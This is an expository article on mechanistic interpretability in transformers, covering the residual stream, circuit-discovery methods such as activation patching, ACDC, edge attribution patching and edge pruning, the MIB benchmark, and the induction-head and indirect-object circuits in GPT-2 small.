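# Finding circuits in trained transformers and building transformers to be interpretable

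## Background: what there is to explain inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Engineers design the architecture and the training process, but training sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover this procedure by examining and altering a network's internal computations. One reason to do this, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that two models with identical inputs and outputs can implement very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

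Researchers can search a trained transformer for the parts responsible for some behaviour, or they can change the architecture or the training so that part of the computation is readable from the start. Both approaches produce a trace, which is an account of which internal parts produced a given output and by what route.

### From tokens to logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

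The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each consists of twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the update is

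$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

Neither step overwrites the old value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each stage. For a fixed input this step is close to multiplication by a constant, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

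Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at $t$ and all earlier positions, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

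Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. Queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while values and $W_O$ determine what it transfers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can study the two separately. In the example sentence, a head might attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name forward.

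An MLP processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the middle vector $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

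### The model as a graph

Substituting the update equation into itself, layer by layer, turns the final state of the stream into one long sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h \mathrm{head}_{\ell,h}(x_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)\Big).$$

The input to a head in layer 7 is the original embedding plus the output of every head and MLP in layers 1 to 6, so researchers can ask how much of that input came from any one of them. This lets them draw the model as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) treats heads and MLPs as the nodes, and the input to a node as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. Every node therefore has an edge to every node downstream, however many layers lie between them. The software that runs the model keeps a running total instead of computing these long-range connections one by one, because that takes far less computation, but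 the two descriptions are equivalent.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. With the token input and the logits, that makes 158 nodes. An edge into a head counts three times, because the query, key and value are separate inputs. Heads in the first layer receive only the token input, and heads in each later layer have thirteen more possible sources than those in the layer before. Across all layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. The total is 32,491, the same figure given in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025).

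The shortest path runs directly from the token input to the logits. It uses only the current token, so it can encode at most which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack". The model needs at least one attention head to use "Mary" from eleven words back in a prediction.

Researchers choose how finely to draw the graph, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Nodes can be whole heads, single neurons, or separate copies of each component at every token position. This choice greatly affects the graph's size. With one copy per position, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts roughly 590,000 edges for sentences of the Mary-and-John type in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in the larger Llama-3-8B.

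### Circuits, features and superposition

A graph with 32,491 edges describes GPT-2 small completely but explains very little about how it works. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers believe is causally responsible for one behaviour. For example, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to completions above 17. An automated search by Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of the graph's edges for this behaviour.

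Heads and MLPs are still large units, and knowing that an MLP matters reveals little about what it computes. The obvious smaller unit is the neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Polysemanticity is part of why early circuit work focused so heavily on attention. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers with no MLPs, and called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness.

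Many researchers now work instead with features, which are directions or units in a model's internal state that represent something describable. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature changes the related behaviour. One of their examples is a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They caution that finding one such direction does not rule out other representations of refusal elsewhere in the model.

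The leading explanation for why features fail to line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on small networks with artificial data, including a case with five features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses an even smaller illustration, with three colours in two dimensions. If the colours are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, the dot product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. When only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −½ for green and blue. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so red is recovered exactly. When red and green are both present, each reads ½, which is weaker but still usable. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading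 is zero. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity, so rare features are the natural candidates for superposition.

Polysemantic neurons are expected if a network uses superposition, but they do not prove that it does. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

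### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and seeing how the output changes. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the identity of the name a head is passing on but still signals that it is a name. Conmy and colleagues prefer to give the component the value it had on a different input, because more interpretability projects have used this method. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2022), who argue that zeros and averages take a model too far from the internal states it could reach.

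Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. For a circuit, the usual test runs the model on a normal sentence but replaces the values on every edge outside the circuit with values from a corrupted sentence. The circuit is faithful if the model still predicts "Mary", according to the simple definition in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Circuits often contain under 5% of the model's edges, so the test often corrupts nearly the whole model.

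Most papers turn this into a number. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}},$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the same distance with every edge cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* instead reports how much task performance the circuit recovers. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on normal sentences and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 3 scores 0.75. The two measures can disagree. A circuit could keep "Mary" well ahead of "John" while shifting probability from both names to unrelated words, and only the first measure would register the change.

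A high score shows that the circuit suffices for the behaviour under that particular ablation, but not whether other components do the same job in parallel. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness (the circuit contains every node the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant nodes), and their circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

### Post-hoc analysis and construction

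The analysis described so far is post-hoc, meaning it happens after training and does not influence it. The alternative is to make a model interpretable by construction, through its architecture or its training.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a test for telling the two apart in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A method is intrinsic, their word for interpretability by construction, if its interpretable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect properties such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They fail the test because deleting a probe leaves the model's output unchanged.

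The test needs some care, because ordinary attention heads also lie on the path, though nothing in their design or training pushes them to be readable. Post-hoc circuit analysis can therefore intervene on the real computation and still find parts that are hard to describe. Gao and colleagues make a similar point. They grant that causal interventions are more faithful than other post-hoc methods, but find the results too fine-grained to explain the model's overall behaviour.

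Some cases fall in between. A model may pass its predictions through named concepts but keep a side channel for whatever they miss. Gao and colleagues still count such a model as intrinsic, though with some loss of fidelity. Classification is also less clear when developers fine-tune an ordinary trained model, that is, train it further, to make it more readable. The survey's example is B-cos LMs, which adapt pretrained language models so that their explanations better reflect the evidence behind a prediction. Barez and colleagues describe another example, by Draye and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a language model until each head attended to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. These models pass the test, but their explanations describe the model after fine-tuning, and similar performance is weak evidence that the original worked the same way.

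### Rudin's argument and the usual reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for building models to be interpretable in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may mislead, because it can reach them from different inputs.

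Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use no racial information beyond what correlates with age and criminal history, so ProPublica had explained its own approximation rather than COMPAS itself.

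Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin does admit that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build, and that many organisations have no one who can build them.

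Rudin's complaint is mainly about a second model that imitates the first. A circuit in a transformer is made of the model's own components, so the complaint does not apply to it in the same form, though it does apply to methods that replace part of the model with something more readable. Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to transfer to transformers, because the evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and raw text has no such columns. Rudin does argue that some interpretability is possible without loss of accuracy in computer vision as well.

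The usual objection to building models to be interpretable is that the constraints reduce capability. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. Gao and colleagues accept that transparent language models historically lacked the necessary expressive power. They believe newer designs can stay competitive, but concede that most tests so far have been at small or moderate scale. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) offers some support to both sides. Forcing more of a model's weights to zero made it easier to interpret but less capable at a fixed size, while larger models improved in both interpretability and capability.

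## How circuits are found

Most searches for circuits follow a routine that Conmy and colleagues set out when they automated part of it. Researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, choose a metric to measure it, and decide how finely to divide the model. They then intervene on the parts, keep those that affect the metric, and try to work out what each one does. Algorithms now do most of the intervening and discarding, but people still choose the prompts and the metric, and do most of the work of explaining the remaining parts.

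### Prompts and metrics

Each normal, or clean, prompt needs a corrupted partner that has the same form but calls for a different answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which takes a plural verb such as "are", with "The key on the cabinet". In the Mary-and-John sentences, it replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

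The choice of partner partly determines which circuit the search finds, because the search responds only to what differs between the two prompts. The key-and-keys pair can show how a model keeps track of number, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, point out that replacing a name with a random one in the corrupted prompt changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name. Good pairs are easy to write for template sentences but hard to write for most real data. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

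The usual metric is the logit difference. When a prompt has many right answers, such as the possible end years of a war, researchers subtract the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. The KL divergence from the full model's predictions works for any task.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one attention head's output with the value it had on the clean prompt, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference comes out at 2, so the head restores

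$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4}$$

of the gap. Fractions for different heads need not add up to one. Two heads that carry the same information might each restore most of the gap alone.

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, inserting corrupted values into a clean run and watching the score fall. The two directions can disagree. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher suppresses attention to either of the first two positions, the softmax moves that weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are suppressed. Knocking out one position at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant,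 whereas restoring either one after suppressing both would bring the output back to 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

Patching a head's output changes what every later component receives. To test a single edge, the connection between the head and one later component, the researcher changes only what that component receives from the head. Exact tests need a separate run of the model for each edge, and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges.

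### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges in turn:

1. It replaces the value on the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, while all the edges it has already removed stay corrupted.
2. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
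3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Each test is a real intervention, but ACDC never restores an edge it has removed. If two edges carry the same information, it can remove whichever it tests first with little effect, and the other then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed their results.

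The choice of replacement values also matters. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

ACDC is also slow. On GPT-2 small, it took over five hours with 200 example sentences and over eleven with 400, using a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*).

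### Edge attribution patching: a gradient estimate

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the separate tests with an estimate. The gradient of the metric $L$ measures how quickly $L$ changes when the value $e$ on an edge changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change that corruption would cause gives the edge's score:

$$\widehat{\Delta L} = (e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

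If corruption lowers a value by 2, and $L$ rises by 0.5 for each unit the value rises, the estimated effect is −1. A backward pass, the same one used in training, computes the gradients for all edges at once, so scoring every edge takes only one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass. This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top $k$.

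In a timing test by Bhaskar and colleagues, EAP took 21 seconds on the 200 sentences that took ACDC five hours. Averaged over three tasks, EAP also agreed better than ACDC with circuits that people had found by hand. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. They suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on that task.

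Agreement with hand-found circuits is an imperfect test. Those circuits contain mistakes, as Syed and colleagues point out, and they exist only for behaviours that someone has already explained. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that circuits could overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still differ in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour.

A gradient is also a local measurement. Suppose the metric is $\min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corruption lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric is flat at $a=3$, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

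*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addresses this with a technique called integrated gradients. The resulting method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ on each, and $h_v$ is the input to node $v$. With $m=5$ in the toy example, $a$ takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps bring it closer to the true value of −1. Five steps were enough in practice, and they take at most about five times as much compute as EAP.

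The blends also make it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP cannot use it because the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero for every edge.

### Where gradient estimates fail

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to its source. If $a$ is a component's value, $\delta$ the change that patching makes and $M$ the metric, then

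$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The first term on the right is the gradient estimate. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the next term measures how sharply the metric curves along the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the component, rather than from the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature through the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections that used local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

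Zhang and Wang instead compute $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ for the whole network, using a second backward pass to avoid constructing the enormous matrix $H$. They divide half the magnitude of this quantity by the magnitude of the gradient estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a small research model, flagging components with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

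For large changes, a multi-step version splits $\delta$ into equal steps and applies the correction at each one. The table below gives errors for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary-and-John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
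| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

A single correction overshoots on Pythia-410M because the patch moves the activations so far. The correction barely helps on factual recall. Integrated gradients, applied to each head separately, is about as accurate as the five-step version on small models, but Zhang and Wang estimate it would take around 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model.

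Errors of this size can change which parts end up in a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient estimate, so a circuit limited to the top 20 heads by that estimate would leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Even a perfect estimate of single patches would miss redundant parts, as in the attention example above. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, alters the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing several parts together. Among other changes, it flattens the softmax so that interchangeable positions no longer cancel each other out. It also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, an input of 3 that passes through weights of 4 and 5 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180, but the gradient estimate for setting the input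 to zero is 360. GIM halves this estimate to the correct value of 180.

Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than the plain gradient estimate on 12 of 13 tasks, but Edin and colleagues report that it finds better circuits. These findings are compatible because Zhang and Wang compared each method with the effect of patching one component, while testing a circuit means removing thousands of edges at once.

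### Learning which edges to keep

A search can also consider all edges together by training a mask over them. In the Edge Pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, the model's weights stay frozen and each edge from $u$ to $v$ gets an adjustable number $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. The input to node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_u \big( z_{uv}\, y_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \tilde{y}_u \big),$$

where $y_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run and $\tilde{y}_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. At $z_{uv}=1$ the edge is intact, and at 0 it is fully corrupted. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's while a penalty pushes more and more of them towards zero. At the end a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or a no.

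The method uses a lot of memory, because each component now has its own mixture of inputs and the software must store every earlier output separately instead of keeping a running total. In return, its running time hardly depends on the number of examples when the number of training steps is fixed. Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges on a varied set of Mary-and-John sentences:

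| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning found a circuit that does better than chance.

Bhaskar and colleagues also used 32 H100s to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same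 way under both prompts. But each circuit gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time, and they did not work out what most of the edges do.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduces DiscoGP, which learns masks over individual weights as well as edges. On three tasks, it kept 2% to 3% of the edges and 1.8% to 3.3% of the weights, with 98% to 100% accuracy, and stayed closer to the full model than when it pruned only edges. Researchers also use learned masks on transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how one task can have many circuits, concludes that methods which optimise all edges jointly tend to outperform heuristic ones.

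### The MIB benchmark

By 2025 most new methods came with their own tasks and definition of success. Seth and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues (2024), note that even the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of two methods. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardises these choices. Its tasks are Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It runs these on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every task on every model. It also supplies the corrupted prompts and keeps a private test set for a public leaderboard.

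The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A single circuit reveals little about a method, since any method can raise $f$ by keeping more edges. MIB therefore has each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two overall scores are

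$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a circuit does the task. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. The two metrics diverge because some components make the right answer less likely. A circuit that omits them can reach $f=2$, twice the full model's logit difference. CPR gives that circuit twice the credit it would get for matching the full model, while CMD penalises it as heavily as an empty circuit.

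EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Methods that select whole components did much worse, partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. More surprisingly, exact activation patching was not always best. Its CMD on the Mary-and-John task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best of any method, but 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

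A separate part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. One example is the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If certain features of a hidden vector encode the carry, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues used this test to compare several ways of dividing up the vector. One was the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Its features did no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates, which MIB calls neurons. When the variable was the answer to a school science question, neurons scored an average of 82% across layers on Gemma and 85% on Llama, while autoencoder features scored 70% and 74%.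 Distributed alignment search, which learns directions to match the proposed variable, did best overall and scored 88% on both models for this variable. No method reliably located the carry, and the models may not use one.

This is a serious result for sparse autoencoders because researchers hoped the autoencoders' features would match meaningful variables better than raw coordinates do. But the test covers only variables that researchers specified in advance, so it does not measure whether the features help people discover variables they had not thought of.

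### Improvements since MIB

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but built circuits from them differently. They found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task switched between helping and hurting when they recomputed the scores on different data samples. They therefore tried discarding unstable edges, reserving a share of each circuit for edges that help, and replacing the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which finds the best-scoring connected set of edges.

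Their chosen combinations brought modest gains, improving CPR and CMD in four of six tests each. The largest CPR gain was on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen, from 2.27 to 2.51, while CMD for the same task in Gemma worsened from 0.066 to 0.076. Integer programming found sets with much higher total scores, but these were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores themselves are the weak point. GIM, which changes the scores, raised average CPR on the public test set from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13, with about the same CMD.

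*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made a larger improvement. Its method learns one ranking of components that works for every circuit size, whereas earlier mask methods need a new training run for each size. Each component has a score $s_i$, and each training step draws a random budget $k$. The algorithm finds a constant $c_k$ for which the values $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. It uses those values as the mask and adjusts the scores to improve the circuit's performance. Because all the circuits come from the same ranking, smaller ones sit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name. On MIB's private test set, the edge-level version averaged a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

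A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits produce several times the full model's logit difference. They isolate the parts that favour the right answer well, but they exaggerate the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because the largest circuit is the whole model. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and gives small circuits much more weight. By that measure, Matryoshka attribution either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. Drawing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

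## Circuits made of attention heads and neurons

Finding the parts that matter for a behaviour doesn't explain what each part does. Researchers worked this out first for attention heads, because a head's attention weights show where it takes information from. They turned to neurons later, and still disagree about whether neurons are good units of explanation.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues described the best-known circuit of attention heads in 2021, in small transformers with no MLPs. The circuit continues sequences that have already appeared in the text. Suppose a story introduces someone with the invented name "Zorvik Tamsen" and later mentions "Zorvik" again. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) The model never saw this name in training, so it cannot rely on a memorised pair of words. It can still predict "Tamsen" with two heads:

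1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "Tamsen", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Zorvik".
2. An induction head in a later layer operates at the second "Zorvik". Its query matches keys at positions whose preceding token was "Zorvik", so it attends to "Tamsen", copies that token forward and raises its logit.

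Without the first head, nothing in the stream at "Tamsen" would connect it to "Zorvik". A one-layer model cannot contain this circuit, because none of its heads receives another head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that induction heads do much of a model's in-context learning, meaning its use of earlier text to predict later text. The heads formed in a short window early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. Ablating them in small models without MLPs removed much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

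In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later narrowed this claim. They found that when a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples, performance, especially in larger models, depends mainly on function vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task. Many of these heads behaved as induction heads earlier in training.

### The indirect-object circuit

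To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to discard the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
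| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | signals the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |
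| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | names | copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads find "went" as they would in the Zorvik example, but here they mainly provide the information that "John" has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and add it to the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues found that the repeated name's earlier position had a larger effect than its identity.

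Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. One suggested cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout. Whatever the cause, backup heads make simple ablation misleading, as attention self-repair does.

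With all other heads fixed at their average values, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference. Because the circuit detects repetition, a second mention of the right name, "Mary", should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

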